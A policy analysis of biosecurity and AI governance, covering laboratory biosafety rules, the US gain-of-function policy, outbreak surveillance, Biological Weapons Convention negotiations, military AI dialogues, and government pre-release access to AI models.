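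To encourage good practice, GovAI suggests that AI companies ask for proof that a user's laboratory meets biosafety standards before giving them access to a model with high-risk biological abilities. This would usefully add to the identity checks that companies already run, because an honest, well-known scientist can still work in an unsafe laboratory. It would not reach users of open-weight models, who may include many of the hobbyists and small laboratories that GovAI is worried about. Because even small companies need money, GovAI's proposal that insurers, investors and funders check biosafety standards might reach more of these users.

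Reporting rules have gaps too. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires the institutions it supports to immediately report any clear exposure at biosafety level 2, and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. These are its current rules, which NIH (2026) compares with a proposed replacement. But they apply to research with engineered or synthetic genetic material, so an accident with an unmodified natural pathogen can fall outside them.

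NIH published a draft of the replacement for comment in August, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, and privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money. It would still not cover companies or hobbyists with no link to NIH. NIH was still considering the draft in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so they cannot apply before June 2027.

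GovAI also wants a central registry of accidents and near misses that covers work done with AI. Near misses are valuable because there are more of them. If ten laboratories report that the same type of glove has torn, other laboratories can stop using it before anyone falls ill. People will report incidents only if they do not expect punishment. A good registry would at first increase the number of incidents reported, so a rise in recorded accidents after laboratories adopt AI could reflect more honest reporting. This is a reason to start collecting data now, before adoption is complete.

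### Automated and remotely run laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Some laboratories also accept instructions from remote customers. Keeping people away from the samples should reduce infections among staff. But robots can detect only what they have sensors for, so they may miss a strange smell, a cracked container or a culture growing much faster than it should, which an experienced technician might notice.

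Responsibility is also harder to assign. A customer may know what an experiment is for but not how the laboratory contains it, and the laboratory's staff may know the equipment without knowing the experiment's purpose. If an AI system has changed the plan overnight, neither may have checked the version that the robots ran. David Manheim told Axios he hoped laboratories would refuse to "let AI systems do arbitrary things that nobody understands".

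GovAI proposes physical containment standards for these laboratories, with stop conditions that halt an experiment until someone has reviewed it. Suppose a biosafety committee has approved experiments to make a harmless bacterium produce more of an enzyme. The laboratory could program the system to stop and wait for a person's approval if it proposed a different organism, if a culture grew at an unexpected rate, or if an air filter failed.

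The conditions for stopping an experiment have to be fairly specific. A system that stops for every surprise would be useless for research, because surprises are often what scientists are looking for. Staff who approve 50 harmless interruptions a day will also probably approve the next one without reading it. The controls need to be separate from the software that plans the experiments, or one fault could disable both.

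### The American policy on dangerous research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how to fight it. For example, they might alter a bird virus to find out which mutations would let it spread among mammals, so that surveillance teams can watch for those mutations. If the altered virus escaped, it could start the kind of epidemic the research was meant to prevent.

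Containment makes an escape unlikely in any one laboratory, but the overall risk grows with the number of laboratories and years. If ten laboratories each had a 0.1% chance a year of releasing such a virus, the chance of at least one release in ten years would be about 10%. Supporters of a ban think no likely benefit justifies such a risk. Opponents reply that the research helps countries prepare for natural epidemics, which will keep happening. Much of the disagreement is about whether safer experiments could provide the same knowledge.

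American rules on gain-of-function research have been unsettled since May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that a new oversight policy was one day from taking effect when President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Officials took more than 14 months to do so.

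The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers research that is capable of causing serious damage to society and that either aims at one of seven outcomes or carries a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity, changing which species it infects and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules were built around a limited list of pathogens, whereas this policy starts from the possible consequences of the research.

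Scientists can still get federal money for research that might produce one of these outcomes, if it passes a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to weigh its risks and benefits and to write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A single national review board, which should normally take no more than 90 days, makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

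The process depends heavily on the first step, in which scientists state whether their projects raise concern. The national board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern, so a scientist who wrongly makes one has at least a 75% chance of avoiding an audit. The penalties are severe enough to deter many people, since an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. They may also lead cautious universities to send harmless projects for review, which would slow the board.

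The policy does not clearly separate banned research from research that needs a review. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and requires a review of research with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it gives no number for either. Two experts could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether the government may fund it. The policy also contradicts itself by allowing potentially dangerous research after a review that includes a risk mitigation plan, even though its own definition says that such a plan is not a way to allow that research.

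SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could be implemented in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall thinks the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy could make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers called for investment in safer facilities and training instead.

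The restrictions are already holding up ordinary research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a magazine article, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. An experiment that made it resistant to treatment would still be worrying, but the pause seems to have halted much research that few people had in mind when they called for a ban.

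These projects were still on hold in late November because NIH had not issued its own rules. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

Privately funded research is a larger gap in oversight. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had already found that oversight mainly covered federally funded research. The new policy requires universities with federal life sciences funding to report privately funded work of this kind every year, but does not forbid it. Institutions with no federal funding do not have to report it. The government says it will explore further measures and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation.

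The policy covers AI only briefly and does not ban research done entirely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Review begins when someone proposes to make the agent. A White House office will also convene a group to monitor AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that this stops well short of banning AI from hazardous projects. Concentrating on physical work is reasonable, because most computer research is harmless and hard to police. But a scientist could publish a dangerous design without proposing to make it, and somebody else could then use it.

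### How countries detect outbreaks

Doctors detect most outbreaks when they see an unusual patient, order a test and report the result. This works well for a distinctive disease in a country with good clinics. It is slower when the symptoms look like influenza, because people may stay at home for days, and a routine test can identify only the diseases it was designed to find.

Wastewater testing avoids some of this delay. In many infections, people pass traces of the pathogen into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill, and one sample can cover a whole town. The testing cannot identify who is infected, and it works poorly for diseases that leave little trace in sewage. Standard wastewater tests also detect only pathogens chosen in advance.

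Broad genetic sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. But a new virus may make up only a tiny share of that material. If one fragment in 100 million came from the virus, a laboratory that read ten million fragments would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it. Reading a billion fragments would yield about ten from the virus, at much greater cost, and an analyst would still have to recognise them among fragments from many harmless microbes.

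Detecting an outbreak earlier helps a lot because outbreaks grow so fast. If cases double every four days, a government that detects the disease 12 days sooner will face an eighth as many cases when it starts to respond. Harvard's Belfer Center nevertheless describes American outbreak detection as too reactive.

Safety rules can also hinder surveillance. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told reporters that the restriction was at odds with the network's purpose. Collecting unknown viruses can expose the people who do it and adds to the stock of pathogens in laboratories, but without it scientists may not discover a new virus until it is already infecting people.

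### BioWatch and the cost of false alarms

The American BioWatch programme samples the air in cities to try to detect a biological attack before people fall ill. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme has struggled with false positives, often triggered by naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in the system and made a rapid response harder.

As with DNA screening, most alarms will be false if real threats are rare. Suppose a network tests 600 air samples a day and each test has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. It would produce about 22 false alarms a year. If it also detected one real attack every 20 years, only about one alarm in 440 would be real. A city official who had already closed the underground railway for three false alarms would have good reason to wait for more evidence the fourth time, but if that alarm were real, the delay would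 waste the early warning.

A second test could solve most of the problem. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, four or five would remain over 20 years, and nearly one confirmed alarm in five would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A harmless soil bacterium that closely resembles a dangerous one could trigger both if they detect the same stretch of DNA, so the second test should detect something different. It also has to be quick, or people will fall ill before the result arrives.

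Systems that use AI and sequencing to detect unknown microbes could produce false alarms, as BioWatch did, but on a larger scale, because almost every sample contains something unfamiliar. Before health officials install such a system, they need to know how often it will raise an alarm and what they will do when it does. A false alarm about an attack would be most dangerous during a military standoff.

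### What AI has added so far

Evidence that AI speeds up the detection of outbreaks is still limited. In the best-known example, the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports, warned its customers on 31 December 2019 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Doctors in the city had already noticed the cases, but the software helped to spread the news.

Much of what governments and companies have announced is still planned. The US Defense Department has an initiative on AI-driven surveillance for biological threats. In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a "bioresilience" programme to help prevent, detect and respond to such threats. The same month, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, medical countermeasures and attribution. The commission consists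 of former senior policymakers from both major US parties, so its proposals may well influence spending, but they are not evidence that the technology works.

Researchers could test a surveillance system by running it on several years of past data, giving it only the data available up to each date, and comparing its results with those of the methods health agencies used at the time. They would need to report both how many days sooner it detected each outbreak and how many false alarms it raised, because a system can detect outbreaks sooner just by raising the alarm more often.

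AI has produced more results in early treatment development, including the protein binders and the AI-designed phages. Phages that kill *E. coli* could one day help patients whose infections resist antibiotics, but turning a laboratory finding into a medicine usually takes years of trials.

### Vaccines, treatments, masks and clean air

A government can begin its emergency response before it knows where a virus came from, and leave the question of blame until it has better evidence. Masks and hospital treatment work the same way whether the source was a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist. Some participants at the Federation's 2025 roundtable called such measures "no-regret" because they help in many situations.

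Vaccines can end an epidemic, but they arrive late. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials, manufacturing and review took up nearly all of that time. An AI system that designed a similar vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. AI might save much more time by predicting which candidates will fail, or by helping scientists prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

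Even if the world met the international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days, countries would also need protection that works from the first day. If cases doubled every four days and nothing slowed them, one case would become more than 33 million in 100 days, although real epidemics slow earlier because people change their behaviour. Existing drugs sometimes help, but doctors need trials to find out which ones, and hospitals that have not agreed in advance to take part can lose weeks.

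Many countries ran short of masks in early 2020, when every government wanted them at once and factories could not keep up. A stockpile makes protective equipment available immediately, provided that someone replaces expired items and knows how to deliver the supplies to hospitals, care homes and the people who keep water and electricity running.

Cleaner indoor air takes the longest of these measures to introduce but is the easiest to use in an emergency. Ventilation, filters and certain kinds of ultraviolet light can remove or disable airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify them. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect two others, and clean air and masks each prevent 30% of infections. Together they would reduce the average to 0.98 (2 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the epidemic would slowly shrink, although neither measure would stop it alone. Neither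 would do much about a disease spread by food or insects. But filters also reduce colds and influenza in ordinary years, which makes it easier to justify the cost of installing them.

Responsibility for this work is spread across many agencies, and participants at the Federation's roundtable thought the lack of a champion had held it back. The US health department told Axios that the country "remains fully equipped" to respond to new threats, citing its handling of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and an Ebola emergency in Africa. Those are achievements, but neither required the country to protect its whole population from a new, fast-spreading airborne disease.

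## Treaties, laws and international dialogues

A country can make its laboratories safer and stockpile medical supplies on its own, but it depends on other governments to report outbreaks promptly and forgo biological weapons. International rules cover both. Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings, and almost none of their agreements address it together with biological risks. The main exception is a series of unofficial talks that began with military AI and later took up biology.

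### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and almost every country has joined. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. The promise also covers equipment for delivering such agents as weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

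The ban depends on purpose and does not list specific pathogens or techniques. It therefore covers AI-designed and natural viruses alike, and members need not amend it each time biology advances. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example. Violations are hard to prove because an inspector could find the same bacteria and equipment in a legal laboratory and an illegal one.

The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging American-backed biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation it proposed. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained.

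In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the United States as hesitant to discuss verification for most of the quarter-century since. Members still exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many governments do not send one and nobody checks those that arrive.

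CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the negotiations, defends the treaty against the charge that it is weak. Many people had feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and the reports give the treaty much of the credit for the fact that they did not. Cross and Carus would give more of the credit to the weapons' limited usefulness. The disagreement cannot be settled from the historical record, because nobody knows what would have happened over the same half-century without the treaty.

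### The working group's final session

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments and help for countries that want to use biology peacefully. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the conference that created the group, so the negotiations have lasted about as long as AI chatbots have been in wide public use.

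The group missed its goal of finishing by the end of 2025. Its final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to agree on a report that week so that the treaty's review conference could act on it in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also noted that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

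Delegates have largely agreed on how to fill the first of these gaps. Under the draft, a Review Group would report on scientific developments to all members every year and provide a compilation to each review conference, held every five years. Members could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. The experts would speak for themselves, not their governments. In August, delegates were still discussing what should happen if an expert concealed a conflict of interest.

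Such a body could not issue orders, but it would help countries that have few specialists of their own. Some delegations in Geneva consist of one person. When researchers designed working phages with AI in 2025, these diplomats had no shared assessment of whether the result mattered for the treaty. The chemical weapons treaty already has a scientific advisory board, which set up a temporary working group on AI. The group published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March.

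CBW Events reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of August. That figure overstates how close the negotiation was to success, because the group works by consensus. One country can block the whole report, and then nobody is bound by the paragraphs agreed earlier. On the first day of the August session, some delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

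The hardest disputes have little to do with AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the argument over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. The dispute also delays the scientific body, because delegates are negotiating it alongside a body for international cooperation and have kept the two texts closely matched. A country that cares mostly about cooperation has little reason to approve the scientific body on its own.

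Relations between governments make agreement even harder. In December 2025, Russian procedural objections cut the members' annual meeting from three days to one, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections in the working group, but the United States has also resisted agreement on several points, including whether the cooperation fund may accept money from bodies such as the European Union.

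Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even with agreement, progress could be slow. Meyer told delegates that measures needing a further round of preparation after 2027 might have to wait for the following review conference, in 2032.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version from October 2025, contains little on AI. Its recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. They encourage governments, on a voluntary basis, to scan for new dangers and share what they find. Meyer was more direct when he opened the August session, citing reports of AI-designed viruses as evidence that governance was falling behind.

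### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to stop analysing the details and take advantage of the political opening. Trump had given few details. According to The Trench, he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and no document followed.

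American officials explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and investigate outbreaks. He didn't mention verification until his last paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. The Trench, whose author has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, found almost nothing in the event about verification itself. CBW Events was more positive, and took the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention.

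The sceptical reading has matched events better so far. In August 2026, American delegates were still questioning the term "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification.

Software could not solve the main problem, which is that members have not agreed to a verification regime. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI could help them collect and compare information but cannot create a regime without their agreement. Suppose a system used satellite images, purchasing records and scientific papers and identified a vaccine plant as probably making weapons. The treaty would give nobody the right to visit it. The accused government could deny the charge and blame the software, and other members would have to decide whom to believe.

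DiEuliis and colleagues add that governments may reject such a system because they fear espionage or cannot see how the algorithm reaches its conclusions. They also warn that a violator could use AI to learn what the system looks for and hide it. A more limited use, such as translating the yearly reports and checking them for contradictions, would avoid most of these problems because people could confirm each finding themselves.

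### Health rules that apply whatever the cause

WHO's International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. A government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours of learning about it. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify WHO. Governments must share what they know about an unusual event whatever its origin, so a health ministry does not have to find out whether a disease is natural, accidental or deliberate before reporting it.

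The International Health Regulations contain no penalty for reporting an outbreak late. Countries that report quickly may also suffer for it, because others often respond with travel and trade restrictions. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency. The United States rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to improve preparation and make access to vaccines fairer. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would set aside part of their vaccines and treatments for WHO to distribute. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*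 (2026) reports that governments were still negotiating the system in September.

The annex also matters for biosecurity, because governments that want to restrict the most sensitive datasets will have to reconcile those restrictions with a promise to share quickly.

Neither health instrument regulates military AI, and WHO does not decide who was responsible for an attack. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but they would normally need the cooperation of the country they visit. None of these rules covers how two governments in a military standoff should discuss an outbreak that one suspects the other of causing.

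### The separate talks on military AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later, it adopted a second resolution that arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. The United States and Russia voted against another 2025 resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

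Autonomous weapons are the subject of separate, older negotiations under a treaty on conventional weapons. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly backed this work. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the latest vote. These resolutions are not binding, and a large majority means less when it excludes countries that build the weapons.

Governments have also held three summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, and support for the resulting texts has shrunk as they have become more specific. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither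 the United States nor China was among them.

The Seoul text comes closest to addressing biological risks and military AI together. It calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons, and for keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. It does not discuss how biological incidents and military AI systems might affect each other.

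Governments also disagree about the UN's separate work on civilian AI. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Given this division, a proposal that also covered military AI and biological weapons would probably attract even less support.

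### From military AI to biology

The dialogue run by INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) moved between the two subjects in the opposite direction. It brings together retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia, India and the United States. These meetings are called Track 2 talks because the participants do not represent their governments, so they can discuss things that officials cannot. Many participants have recently left government and still talk to former colleagues.

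DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes talks that match this dialogue in place, date and subject, though it does not name the organisers. The Chinese and American participants first worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. This was slow because the two sides used apparently equivalent words differently. They then moved on to standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

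In one exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot because an algorithm malfunctioned. Participants realised that the second country would never believe it was an accident unless the first had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. A former American official told DefenseScoop that this persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles. A country whose laboratory leaked a virus during a standoff would have similar difficulty convincing its rival that the leak was an accident.

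At a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology. The former official said the dialogue chose this topic because language models and biological design tools might together help a terrorist. The official did not suggest that military and biological risks rise together. Over the following 18 months, the group met in Geneva, Shanghai and online. INHR presented the group's recommendations on 12 December 2025, at a 45-minute event during the working group's session in Geneva. The invitation, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025), lists speakers from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an Indian military think tank.

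Fourteen organisations, including some from China, Russia, India and the United States, endorsed the 20 recommendations. CNAS did not, because it never endorses documents as an institution. The recommendations are for governments and cover only outcomes serious enough to cause harm worldwide. Four are especially relevant here.

- **Testing whole systems.** Governments should develop ways to test combinations of AI models, robots and other tools. A chatbot, a protein design program and an automated laboratory might each pass a test alone and still be dangerous when an AI agent operates all three.
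- **National contact points.** Each government should name one institution to connect its officials for national security, disease control and AI security. It should also name a technical contact for other governments.
- **Information sharing.** Governments should set up lasting arrangements for telling one another about threats that involve AI and biology, to help with counterterrorism and threats to international peace.
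- **DNA screening.** Governments should adopt policies for screening orders and customers that also cover the makers of benchtop machines.

The contact points are the most useful of these for the link between biological and military risks. If a defence ministry heard of an unexplained disease near a rival's naval base, it could ask its own health officials what they knew, and they could use the contact point to put a technical question to their counterparts abroad without going through the military. This would cost little, but it would work only if both governments had appointed someone and trusted that person's answers. A hostile government could also use the channel to mislead.

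Another recommendation is that governments distinguish kinds of risk "in a granular approach", for instance by separating biosafety from biosecurity and general-purpose models from biological ones. That advice is hard to reconcile with a single score for all AI risks. Although the recommendations came out of talks on military AI, none includes a rule for military systems, and INHR does not estimate how strongly biological and military risks are correlated. The dialogue is good evidence that the same people can work productively on both subjects, but it does not establish that the risks are connected.

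Many of INHR's recommendations leave governments a lot of discretion, asking them to consider, explore or encourage something. On open-weight models, for example, INHR asks governments to consider when regulation might be appropriate. Experts from rival countries might not have agreed on anything firmer, and not every participant agreed with everything in the final text.

### A joint statement by Chinese and American experts

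A shorter statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is firmer on some points. NTI published it after another series of unofficial talks, and it sets out seven shared priorities. It calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, whereas INHR had left open whether screening should be mandatory. It also supports jointly assessing new biological risks, including those involving AI, and setting common standards for overseeing dual-use research.

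The two organisations agree that nobody should ever create mirror life. These would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Nobody can make such an organism yet, so a ban now would disrupt little research.

The statement concentrates on misuse by non-state actors and does not mention military AI. This focus probably made agreement possible, because neither side had to discuss its suspicions about the other's government. It also leaves out suspicion between states, the situation in which biological and military risks are most likely to overlap.

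Official talks between the two countries have been narrower. Their governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in 2023 without unofficial talks. This is plausible, but the participant has an interest in showing that the talks work.

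### Government access to models before release

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to test a model with question sets and computer tasks, but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that knows the government can block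 its product will find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

The new safeguard that Poireault described when Anthropic's models came back concerned cybersecurity, so the episode is not evidence that officials were acting on biological risk. Outsiders can learn little more about the framework because, as The Information reported in early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials may already be comparing a model's biological and military test results, or they may never have considered doing so.

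The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those they should examine. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one.

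The law has two large gaps in its coverage of military and biological AI. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest duties also apply only to general-purpose models, and the law presumes they apply to any such model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Most biological AI models are too specialised, and were trained with far too little computing power, to fall under those duties.

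### What is binding and what has been enforced

| Measure | Legal force | Checks and enforcement | Coverage of the other risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding on members | No inspections; complaints go to the Security Council | No rules on military AI |
| International Health Regulations | Binding on most countries | No penalties for late reports | No rules on military AI |
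| Pandemic Agreement | Not yet in force | None yet | No rules on military AI |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Not binding | None | Concerned with military uses |
| REAIM summit texts | Voluntary | None | Seoul text opposes AI aiding weapons of mass destruction |
| INHR recommendations | Advice to governments | None | Grew out of military AI talks but propose no military rules |
| American access before release | Voluntary on paper | One forced withdrawal, under export law | Unpublished |
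| EU AI Act | Binding on developers | Fines possible since August 2026 | Covers biological risk but exempts military AI |

Legally binding rules have not always been enforced more strictly than voluntary ones. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it came into force and never faced a penalty under the treaty. In 1992 the United States and Britain persuaded Russia to accept visits to some of its biological facilities under a separate arrangement, which collapsed within a few years, before Western experts had seen the main military laboratories. The American framework of 2026 is officially voluntary, yet a company had to withdraw its best models within the month.

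Export controls worked quickly because one government had power over one company on its own territory. They would not have worked on a foreign developer or an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A company also cannot easily challenge a decision when the government has not published the standard it applied. The European rules are easier to predict, but the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.
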